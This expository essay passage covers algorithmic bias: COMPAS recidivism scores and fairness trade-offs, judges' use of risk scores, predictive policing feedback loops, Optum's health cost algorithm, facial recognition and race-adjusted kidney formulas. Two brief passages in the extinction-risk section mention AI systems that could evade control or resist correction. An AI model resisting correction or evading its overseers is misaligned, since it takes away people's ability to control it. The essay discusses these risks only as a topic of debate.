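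Google may have had fair criticisms of the paper, but reviewers who find a reference missing usually ask the writers to add it. Independent reviewers accepted the paper, and Gebru's coauthors presented it at FAccT in March 2021. By then Google had also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with Gebru, saying she had broken its rules by moving files out of the company. According to *Timnit Gebru*, a page of AI news items, Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new center for responsible AI.

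O'Neil had predicted this sort of conflict. In a 2017 article, she wrote that technologists at private companies are "not in a position to critique their own work." *Contra Cathy O'Neil, The 'Ivory Tower' Does Not 'Ignore Tech'* (2017) quotes this passage to criticize it.

### Company ethics teams

In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the software that cropped their pictures seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. Twitter had tested the software before releasing it, but its ethics team tested it again more thoroughly and published the results. In pictures of one white and one Black person, the software favored the white person by about 4 percent compared with an even split. Twitter decided that people should choose how to crop their own pictures, and began showing whole photographs on phones. In *Import AI 250*, Clark (2021) presents Twitter's published analysis as an example of how companies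 might respond to criticism.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off almost all of its machine learning ethics team within days. Microsoft closed one of its ethics teams in March 2023, though it kept a separate office that sets its rules for responsible AI. In November 2023 Meta broke up its responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI. Moving ethics staff into product teams makes the problem O'Neil described worse, because they then answer to managers who want to release the product. A company can still reasonably argue that they do more good working on products than writing reports about them.

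Published principles have lasted longer than the teams, perhaps because they cost less to maintain. In 2018 Google promised to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias and not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped the weapons promise but kept a commitment to avoid unfair bias.

In 2026 it is still hard for outsiders to check whether a company keeps such a commitment. Researchers could check pymetrics's hiring software only because the company let them. Twitter's users found the problem with its photo cropping themselves because anyone could post two faces and look at the result, but outsiders can't test a lender's model that way.

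### Present harms and extinction

Since 2023 many researchers have argued about a different danger, that AI could cause human extinction. In May of that year, hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Gebru and others had already objected to an open letter about advanced AI, saying that it focused on imaginary risks and ignored people whom AI was already harming.

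An essay in Flux questions why the people who profit from AI are leading the calls to worry about extinction, and suggests that warning about a hypothetical threat demands much less of them than fixing the harms they cause now. It also says there is no obvious path from software that predicts the next word to an AI that could get around people's efforts to control it. That claim was easier to believe before AI agents could work alone for long periods on difficult software. The point about motives doesn't show that the risk is small, and it doesn't explain why academics with nothing to sell signed the statement.

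People who worry that AI could cause human extinction reply that a danger to everyone deserves attention even if it is uncertain, and that this danger is related to algorithmic bias. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) treats the two as one subject. A lender that wants to know who is creditworthy but trains its model on late payments gets a model that predicts something slightly different. Those worried about extinction fear that somebody will make the same kind of mistake with a system powerful enough to resist correction.

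In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether worry about catastrophic risks from AI crowds out worry about its present harms. They registered their plans in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its present effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

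Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. Hoes told the University of Zurich that talking about long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay by someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, objects to her calling it "sci-fi doom" but points out that any bias she had would have favored the opposite conclusion.

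These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about discrimination. They are weaker evidence about the people Gebru was most concerned about. A reader can worry about both problems at once, but foundations have limited grant money and legislatures have limited time for hearings. The experiments also measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, not the effects of reading such headlines for years.

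Talk of AI causing human extinction may not be the best way to get the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who were looking for messages that would build support for regulating AI, argue that it has not led to any lasting public campaign, and that people become more concerned when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. The examples they emphasize do not include racial bias, which Noble and Benjamin wrote about.

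## Do risk scores treat people more fairly than judges and police do?

COMPAS, the risk score that drew many of those researchers into the subject, comes from the company Northpointe, now equivant. It gives criminal defendants scores from 1 to 10, including one for their risk of reoffending. By 2018 it had scored more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

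ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters obtained two years of Broward County's scores under Florida's open-records law and searched court files to see who had reoffended. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They treated any score of 5 or more as a warning that the person might reoffend.

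| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negatives, among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrests, among those scored 5 or more | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe defended the score with the third row, which showed that warnings came true about equally often for both races. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended it in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, after checking that it was calibrated. ProPublica replied that about 40 percent of the warnings were wrong for each race, but that Black defendants were still twice as likely to get a warning and not reoffend.

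The economist Matias Barenstein later found a mistake in the reporters' data. Among people with less than two years of records, the reporters had dropped those with no new arrest but kept those with one. This raised the overall rearrest rate from about 36 to 45 percent, so the warnings looked more reliable than they were. It made little difference to the false positive rates, and the racial gap remained.

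The score was less consistent between the sexes. Among people in its highest category, 61 percent of men reoffended but only 48 percent of women. A judge who assumed that the same score meant the same risk for both would therefore have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward didn't use.

### Why the error rates could not match

Suppose a court scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B. Half of group A and a quarter of group B will reoffend. In both groups, the score flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend.

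| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 750 (13.3%) |

A 60 percent success rate means two wrong flags for every three right ones. Group A has twice as many reoffenders to flag, so it also gets twice as many wrong flags. It also has fewer people who would not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

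Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here p is the group's reoffending rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. The false positive rate is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 40 percent, for group A and 1/3 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 13.3 percent, for group B. If two groups have the same v and s but different p, their false positive rates have to differ. In the Broward data, p was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white ones.

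The court could lower group A's false positive rate to 13.3 percent and keep its flags just as reliable, but it would then flag only 100 of the 500 future reoffenders instead of 300. Chouldechova calculated that a court doing this in Broward would miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended.

The court could also drop the requirement that a flag indicate the same risk of reoffending in both groups. A score that flagged 60 percent of reoffenders and 20 percent of everyone else in each group would have equal error rates. But 75 percent of the people it flagged in group A would reoffend, compared with 50 percent in group B. A judge who treated every flag alike would be too hard on group B.

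Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions. The score should be calibrated in each group, the average score of people who go on to reoffend should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of people who do not. No score can meet all three unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal rates or nearly perfect predictions. The proof applies to any method of estimating risk, so a judge who estimates it in her head would face the same conflict.

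### What the proofs leave open

As with the lender, unequal error rates don't by themselves show that Northpointe did something wrong. But the mathematics doesn't show that the gap had to be so large. If 80 percent of the invented court's flags were right and the score still flagged 60 percent of reoffenders, the false positive rates would be 15 and 5 percent, and the gap would shrink from almost 27 percentage points to 10.

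It also doesn't show which measure a court should care about. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one," and points out that the harm depends on what happens to people with high scores. If a high score keeps people in jail, those who would have done nothing wrong have a strong complaint about false positives. If it gets people into a job program, a false positive does little harm, and those the score misses have more reason to object.

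Equalizing false positive rates can also increase violent crime. Researchers estimated from the Broward records that if a court detained 30 percent of defendants, choosing them to equalize these rates would lead to about 7 percent more violent crime than detaining those with the highest risk. Some of the victims would be Black. A court could reasonably accept the additional crime to avoid jailing so many harmless Black defendants, or reasonably refuse.

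All these calculations use arrests as a proxy for crime. If 400 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit another crime, but the police catch 300 of them in one group and 200 in the other, a score calibrated to arrest records will put the groups' risks at 30 and 20 percent. Chouldechova raises this possibility and notes that in 2015 the police solved only 46 percent of the violent crimes and 19 percent of the property crimes they knew about.

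### Are the scores more accurate than people?

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three coauthors published the study of bail hearings that Miller cited in his defense of algorithms. New York judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a model on past cases and found that judges had released almost half of the 1 percent of defendants it rated riskiest. More than half of those released then failed to appear.

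The model was hard to test because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, just as the lender could not learn from the applicants it rejected. The researchers could partly get around this because some judges are more lenient than others and cases reach them more or less at random. They took the people whom lenient judges had released, used the model to pick some of them to jail, and compared its picks with those of stricter judges. One simulation suggested that using the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 percent fewer people without more missed dates. The researchers thought it could do so while reducing racial disparities.

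Courthouse News reports that Rambachan, an economist at MIT, analyzed 758,027 decisions by New York judges and found that at least 32 percent of the judges made choices "inconsistent with expected utility maximization." If these judges were predicting risk accurately, no consistent way of weighing the harms of jailing people against the harms of releasing them could explain their decisions. This is a serious failing, but he did not prove it for most of the judges.

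Judges are not racially neutral either. In New York, they released white defendants more often than Black defendants, by about seven percentage points. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull estimated that about two-thirds of this difference, or between four and five points, was a gap between people with the same risk of misconduct. But when they built a machine-learning model that did not use race, it recommended release for white defendants eight points more often than for Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. So a model with better forecasts could still treat equally safe people less equally than the judges did, which makes it seem much less certain that such models would reduce disparities.

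People with no legal training predicted reoffending almost as accurately as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, recruited 400 people online and gave each one short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants. On average, the participants were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions did about as well as COMPAS with its 137 pieces of information. The *Official Response to Science Advances*, from equivant, objected that most of the 137 are for identifying people's needs and are not used in the risk score.

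That correction doesn't help the company much, since a formula that anyone can work out on paper still matched its product. That match also weakens the case for keeping COMPAS's formula secret. In his reply to O'Neil, Caleb Watney cited the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison partly because COMPAS rated him high risk. Loomis asked to examine the formula, but the state's supreme court refused in 2016, while warning judges not to let a score decide a sentence. If two public facts predict about as well, a court loses little accuracy by insisting on a formula that the defendant can check.

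In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task too easy. Participants saw five facts about each person, all of them relevant, and learned after every guess whether they were right. A judge has to pick out what matters from a file full of irrelevant details, and may never learn whether the defendant reoffended.

When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment, people again did about as well as COMPAS, but they did worse on three other data sets. In one test they had to predict which defendants would be arrested for violent crime, and only 11 percent were. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time. People without feedback were right 60 percent of the time, because they expected far too much violence even after the researchers told them the true rate. Feedback raised their accuracy to 83 percent.

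Predicting that nobody would be violent would also have been right 89 percent of the time, so the 89 percent is less impressive than it sounds. A fairer test is whether a method can sort people by risk. When people with fuller descriptions but no feedback assessed offenders from a southwestern state, the half they judged riskier included 58 percent of those who later went back to prison, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The riskier half according to the LSI-R, an established risk score, included 74 percent.

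According to Scientific American, researchers who had worked on the earlier study contested these results. None of the participants were judges, so neither experiment establishes how judges would compare. But the later one suggests that a simple score can be more accurate than unaided guesses when serious crime is rare and people get no feedback, as is true for most judges.

### What judges do with the scores

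Almost no court makes decisions by risk score alone. In 2011 Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions and made release without money bail the normal choice for people at low or moderate risk. According to The Intercept (2020), law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but more than half of the gain had disappeared by early 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said. Her study also found that missed court dates and crime by people awaiting trial rose slightly, although supporters had hoped better information would reduce both.

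The economist Alex Albright reported in 2019 that Kentucky judges were more likely to overrule a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black, so the same score can benefit one defendant more than another.

Judges in Kentucky were already getting risk predictions before the law changed. The change added a recommendation to them, which made judges noticeably more lenient in cases where the prediction was the same as before. So part of the apparent benefit of the predictions came from an official suggestion to release people.

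Defenders of risk scores often cite New Jersey as a success. Watney told O'Neil that the state's jail population fell by 20 percent in the first six months after it introduced risk assessment software. He doubted that the reform would have happened without the software, and he may be right about the politics. But New Jersey also nearly abolished money bail at the time, which would have reduced the jail population substantially even without the software.

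The most thorough evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia. In the early 2000s, its courts began to score people convicted of nonviolent felonies so that those at low risk could avoid prison or jail. Judges could ignore the score. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared otherwise very similar people just on either side of the cutoff for recommending leniency. Those who scored just low enough for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

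The score affected judges' decisions, but harsher treatment of people with high scores canceled out leniency toward those with low ones, and the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change. Stevenson and Doleac also found no reliable evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if judges were now locking up the people most likely to reoffend. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), again reports no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

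Black defendants had higher scores on average, but the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences did not measurably widen across the state, where judges had already been sentencing unequally without the score. The gap did widen in the courts that relied on the score most, partly because judges there were more likely to be lenient despite a high score if the defendant was white.

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a widely used bail score called the Public Safety Assessment. The court gave the judge the score in some cases and withheld it in others, more or less at random. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2025 that seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the score automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made alone, mainly because more people who didn't need the incentive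 would have been required to post cash bail. The researchers also tried an older language model as a substitute judge, and it too did worse than the judge alone.

This finding can be reconciled with the New York simulation because the two tested different kinds of tools. The New York model searched hundreds of thousands of cases for patterns, while the Wisconsin score adds up points for a few facts, such as age and past convictions, that a judge can already read in the file. A much more capable model might do better, but courts mostly use simple scores like Wisconsin's.

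Judges don't always improve decisions by overruling a score. Economists estimated that about nine in ten bail judges in one large American city did worse than the algorithm would have when they departed from its recommendations. The remaining tenth did better on both accuracy and racial fairness. This suggests that courts should find out which judges have good reasons for departing from the score. Few courts seem to do this, probably because it would be politically awkward.

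### Why a better forecast may not produce a better decision

Part of the explanation in Virginia is that judges care about more than risk. Young people reoffend more often than older people, so age counts heavily in almost every score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because a 19-year-old is less to blame than an older adult. According to Stevenson and Doleac, introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points compared with older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had strictly followed the score.

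A researcher who looks only at forecasts would count each of those lenient sentences as a judge's mistake. Some may have been, but many were probably deliberate. The New York simulation has the same problem, because it leaves out reasons for release that are unrelated to whether the defendant will return to court. A judge might release a risky defendant because she is the only parent of a small child. He may be right to, and a more accurate estimate of her risk won't change his mind.

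Judges also worry about blame, since the public will hear about it if someone they release commits a terrible crime, but not if someone they jail would have been harmless. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only justify longer sentences than usual, yet their sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency they had been afraid to show.

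*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial hearings, points out that a score that misrepresents someone's risk can damage the legitimacy of both the score and the official who uses it. A judge who expects to be criticized for following a bad score has a reason not to rely on scores.

The other problem is that a court can't tell from a forecast what to do about the risk. Suppose 100 people each have a 40 percent chance of missing their court date. Jailing all of them would prevent 40 absences, but it would also lock up 60 people who would have turned up. Text message reminders are much cheaper, and in New York City they reduced missed appearances for minor offenses by about a fifth. A similar reduction here would prevent eight absences without jailing anyone. That may not be enough when the charge is serious, but the judge would see the same risk score whether the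 charge was serious or minor.

Jailing people before trial can also change the future that a risk score is meant to predict. In a 2018 study of Philadelphia and Miami, Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang found that pretrial detention made defendants more likely to be convicted, mostly because they pleaded guilty, and less likely to have a regular job later. A court that considers only how dangerous a defendant is will overlook these harms, even if its forecast is accurate.

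The accuracy of the forecasts is also limited. Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better model for Virginia and found that even under ideal conditions it explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. It could separate higher-risk groups from lower-risk ones, but it could predict very little about what any one person would do.

### Does predictive policing create its own evidence?

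O'Neil's other criminal justice example is software that forecasts where crime will happen. As Raher (2017) explains in *Automated Justice*, O'Neil argued that the software sends police to poor neighborhoods, where they make more arrests for minor offenses, and that those arrests go into the data and bring the police back. She allowed that a program limited to burglary, car theft and violent crime might be useful. She was right to make this distinction, for the same reason that Benjamin's argument about crime forecasts was stronger for drug arrests than for murder.

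In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the argument on Oakland, California. They used a national survey to estimate where the city's drug users lived, and found them spread fairly evenly. Drug arrests, however, were concentrated in a few poor, mostly nonwhite areas. Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm on the arrest records. The algorithm had been published by the founders of PredPol, the best-known predictive policing company. Police following its predictions would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would record 20 percent more crime in the targeted areas, the algorithm predicted an increasingly high likelihood of crime in those same areas.

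Oakland wasn't using the software, and PredPol said it did not make predictions from drug arrests. The simulation therefore shows what could go wrong if a police force used the wrong data, but not that this was happening anywhere.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues modeled the loop mathematically in 2018. In an invented example, two areas have the same amount of crime, and every patrol finds one offense a day wherever it goes. Past policing has left 60 offenses on record in the first area and 40 in the second. The police have ten patrols.

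| How the police assign patrols | First area's record after ten days | Second area's record after ten days | First area's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the area with more recorded crime | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| In proportion to recorded crime | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Five to each area | 110 | 90 | 55% |

Under the first rule, the police never visit the second area again, so nothing can correct their mistake. The second rule also preserves the original error indefinitely, although it seems more cautious. Ensign and colleagues proved that if the first area really did have slightly more crime, the second rule would gradually send almost every patrol there. They proposed fixing this by giving less weight to offenses found where the police were likely to be looking. In the example, six patrols find six offenses in one area and four patrols find four in the other, so the rate is one offense per patrol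 in both.

Crime reports from the public weaken the feedback loop because they include crimes in places the police aren't watching. They don't remove it completely if the data also include crimes that patrols discover, and people who distrust the police may not report crimes at all.

The best field evidence comes from Los Angeles, where police divisions tried PredPol's method in a randomized trial. On some days the software chose where officers patrolled, and on others the department's crime analysts did. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler reported in 2018 that the racial mix of people arrested was about the same under both. Officers made more arrests in the places the software picked, but no more than expected given the higher crime there. An earlier paper on the trial found that the software correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did, and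 that patrols guided by it reduced crime by about 7 percent.

Brantingham and Mohler helped found PredPol, so they had a financial interest in the result, although random assignment makes the result harder to bias. More importantly, they compared the software with analysts who knew the same neighborhoods and used the same kind of crime reports. If both sent police to the same wrong places, the racial mix of arrests would match. The trial is good evidence that the software didn't make arrests more racially unequal than the analysts did, but it provides little evidence about a feedback loop that might take years to develop.

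In 2021, The Markup found a much larger collection of PredPol's forecasts on an unsecured server. Working with Gizmodo, its reporters analyzed more than 5.9 million predictions for 38 places. In most of these places, the software predicted crime more often in neighborhoods with more Black and Latino residents than in whiter ones. It predicted crime in some areas almost every day. The company replied that its forecasts were based on crimes reported by victims.

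Without an independent record of crime, the reporters could not tell how much of the pattern was due to bias. But they used records from some of the police departments to check the next step in the loop, whether predictions led to arrests. Arrest rates in the targeted places were about the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. This is evidence against O'Neil's loop, at least in those departments, though the reason may be that many officers ignored the predictions.

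In 2023 The Markup tested whether the software worked, which was Broussard's question. It compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes people reported there in 2018. Fewer than 100 predictions, less than half of 1 percent, matched the type, place and shift of a reported crime. The low figure was partly unavoidable, since few city blocks have a burglary on any given evening, and random guesses would have done badly too. But an officer who checked all of the roughly 80 predictions the department received each day would have found almost nothing, and Plainfield's police said they hardly used them.

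Forecasts about named people can do harm more directly. Chicago kept a list of the people it considered most likely to be involved in a shooting, supposedly to offer them help. RAND researchers reported in 2016 that people on the list were no less likely than similar people to become victims, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police had apparently used the list to look for suspects. That comes close to a real feedback loop, since an arrest could raise a person's score. Chicago dropped the program in 2019.

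### Where courts and police still use them

Risk scores remain common in American courts. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *Online Appendix*, list states that use some form of them at sentencing, including Alabama, Idaho, Illinois, Nebraska, Oregon and, for sex offenders only, Colorado. California's legislature voted to replace cash bail with risk assessment, but voters rejected the law in 2020. The bail industry campaigned against it, as did some civil rights groups that disliked cash bail but thought the scores would be no fairer.

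Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing the cost. Santa Cruz, one of the company's first customers, banned predictive policing two months later. New Orleans and Oakland also passed bans. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023, but SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors to police, hired Geolitica's engineers and has its own software for directing patrols.

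In February 2025 the European Union banned systems that rely solely on a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places, so police there can still buy the kind of software that Los Angeles gave up. In Britain, where the ban doesn't apply, Amnesty International reported the same month that almost three-quarters of police forces had used some form of predictive policing, most of it aimed at places.

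## Should a biased system be repaired or abandoned?

Los Angeles and Santa Cruz abandoned predictive policing. But few people wanted hospitals to abandon a scoring program that turned out to be biased, because its purpose was to find very sick patients and give them more help.

The software came from Optum, a large health services company. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) described how one academic hospital used it. The hospital offered some patients dedicated nurses and extra appointments, but didn't have enough places for everyone. Each year the software scored all primary care patients in certain insurance plans. Those in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and doctors considered others in the top 45 percent.

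The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year. It did not use race. Predicted cost was a proxy for how much care the patient needed, which seemed sensible because sick people usually cost more and insurers keep good records of what they pay.

But the health system spent, on average, $1,801 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. If each extra illness adds about $1,800 to a patient's costs, a Black patient would need one more illness than a white patient to get the same score. The actual gap at the cutoff for automatic entry was about that size, with Black patients averaging 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

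The score was calibrated for cost but badly biased as a measure of illness, so checking its forecasts against actual spending would have revealed little wrong. In the top 5 percent of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the hospital's records, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

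| Model's target | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The study is better known for a larger figure, an estimated rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, which is probably too high. To get it, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, but moved up none of the sick white patients below it. They also used patients' actual illnesses, information that no model would have in advance.

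*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the hospital case to examine another choice, which information a model should use. If people who live far from a hospital go there less often, distance will help a model predict spending, but it will also push sick people from remote areas down the list.

Optum repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than its white patients. When the company and the researchers tried a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

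Optum still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading," arguing that doctors' expertise mattered more than the cost model, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. But the hospital's records show that doctors corrected very little of the model's bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who entered the program. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have produced 18.3 percent, and picking the sickest at each score would have produced 26.9 percent.

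The 84 percent measures an improvement in the ranking, not in patients' health, and such a program may help patients less than expected. In a trial of an intensive program for very sick patients in Camden, New Jersey, reported in 2020, about 62 percent of patients were back in the hospital within six months, whether or not they had received the extra help.

### Automated racism or an easy repair?

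In a commentary on the study in the same issue of *Science*, Benjamin imagined the software in use in 1951, when Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five, went to Johns Hopkins Hospital with the cancer that killed her that year. In this scenario, the software learns from decades of low spending on Black patients and underestimates how much care Lacks needs, so the hospital sends her home. In reality, the hospital put her in a segregated ward. Benjamin argues that segregation shaped the records that software now learns from, and that this is how Jim Crow leads to the New Jim Code.

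Lacks is an awkward example, because she seems to have received the standard treatment of the time for an unusually aggressive cancer. But the argument about the records doesn't depend on her case.

Benjamin also objected to the study's wording. The researchers had written that "something about the interactions of Black patients with the health care system" reduced their use of care. She thought this hid who was responsible, and wrote that Black patients do not cost less "so much as they are valued less." The researchers had listed discrimination by doctors among the possible causes, but they couldn't tell from their data how much of the gap this explained.

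A repaired score would leave the $1,801 gap in place for everyone outside the program. Benjamin wanted tools that examine how institutions put people at risk, instead of only scoring people. A hospital could use the same records to check which of its clinics spend less on Black patients than on other patients with the same illnesses.

Mullainathan, who helped run the study, was more hopeful, because he had found discrimination by employers much harder to detect and correct than bias in the software. His team offered health systems free help building a fairer version, and many accepted. He also recalled a portrait taken at Sears soon after his family came from India, in which their faces barely showed because the equipment was set for white skin. He wrote that a camera like that is much easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

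Benjamin uses the same history of photography but emphasizes how long the film industry took to act. Both are right about film, because Kodak was able to fix it but took decades to do so.

O'Neil's experience with Optum suggests that the same can happen with software. She told the SuperDataScience Podcast that soon after founding her auditing company, she warned Optum's executives that their algorithms could be racist, given how badly American health care had treated Black people. She said they told her they weren't going to worry about it or pay her to help. This is her own recollection of a sales pitch, and a general warning is much less useful than identifying a specific fault, but she had guessed correctly where to look.

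Obermeyer and colleagues got their data from a hospital and approached Optum only after finishing their study. The bias was easy to repair once outsiders had found it, but they could find it only because the hospital gave them access. Mullainathan partly accepts this point, since he wanted companies to be required to store their data so that a well-funded agency could inspect it. Another report in the AI Incident Database describes New York regulators telling Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study.

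Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, compares blaming a biased algorithm to blaming a mirror for showing a bruise. The comparison fits what the researchers learned about health spending, but the algorithm, unlike a mirror, was also used to decide who got a nurse.

### Facial recognition became more accurate

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and the photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The results embarrassed the companies, and Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018.

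| Errors on darker-skinned women | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Amazon's program, which the original study had not tested, was wrong about 31 percent of these women in 2018. This is good evidence for Mullainathan's view, and it also suggests that companies fix the faults that others have publicly exposed. Microsoft had made the most accurate of these programs and had more or less solved the problem of accuracy. Yet it decided that the product was a bad idea, and in 2022 it announced that it would stop offering software that guesses people's sex, age or emotions from their faces.

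Software that identifies people by their faces has improved too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, found that searches of a database of 12 million people failed to find the right person 0.2 percent of the time in 2018, down from 4 percent in 2014. In 2019 it reported that many programs were still 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two different Black or Asian faces as two white ones, though the gaps were much smaller in the best programs.

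More accurate facial recognition doesn't eliminate wrongful arrests. If police search for a thief whose picture isn't in the database, everyone the software suggests is innocent, and better software will find a closer lookalike. A witness who then sees the lookalike's photograph may well identify that person as the thief.

Something like this happened to Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for stealing watches. The software had suggested his old driver's license photo. A security contractor, who had seen only the store's video, then chose him from a set of pictures. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2023 the same police force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight such arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people.

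Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a face search, or on a photo lineup that follows such a search without other evidence. The settlement is also a repair, but of police procedure rather than the software.

A correct match can also be unjust. In November 2022 Kelly Conlon took her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a show at Radio City Music Hall in New York. Security staff turned her away because facial recognition had correctly identified her as a lawyer at a firm that was suing a company under the same ownership as the venue. Conlon wasn't working on the case. Making the system more accurate would not have helped her.

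Nabil Hassein, a programmer, had made this argument about policing in 2017. He didn't want facial recognition to work better on Black people, because he expected the police to use it against them. The difficulty with his position is that bad software sometimes recognizes the wrong person instead of recognizing no one.

### Taking race out of a kidney test

Kidney medicine offers better evidence about repair, because transplant records show what happened to patients afterward. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys work. A patient who isn't on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20.

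For years the usual formulas also multiplied the result for Black patients, by 1.159 in one formula and 1.210 in another, according to HCPLive (2026). The studies behind the formulas had found that Black participants had better kidney function than their creatinine suggested. If the first formula gave a white patient an estimate of 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result would have scored almost 21, too high to qualify.

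Deleting race could not have fixed Optum's software, which didn't use it, but it was the obvious repair for the kidney formulas. On July 27, 2022, the national transplant network banned formulas that included race, according to SRTR (2024), the registry that analyzes transplant data. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban did not help Black patients already on the list, who had lost waiting time under the old formula. In January 2023 the network began a second repair to restore that time.

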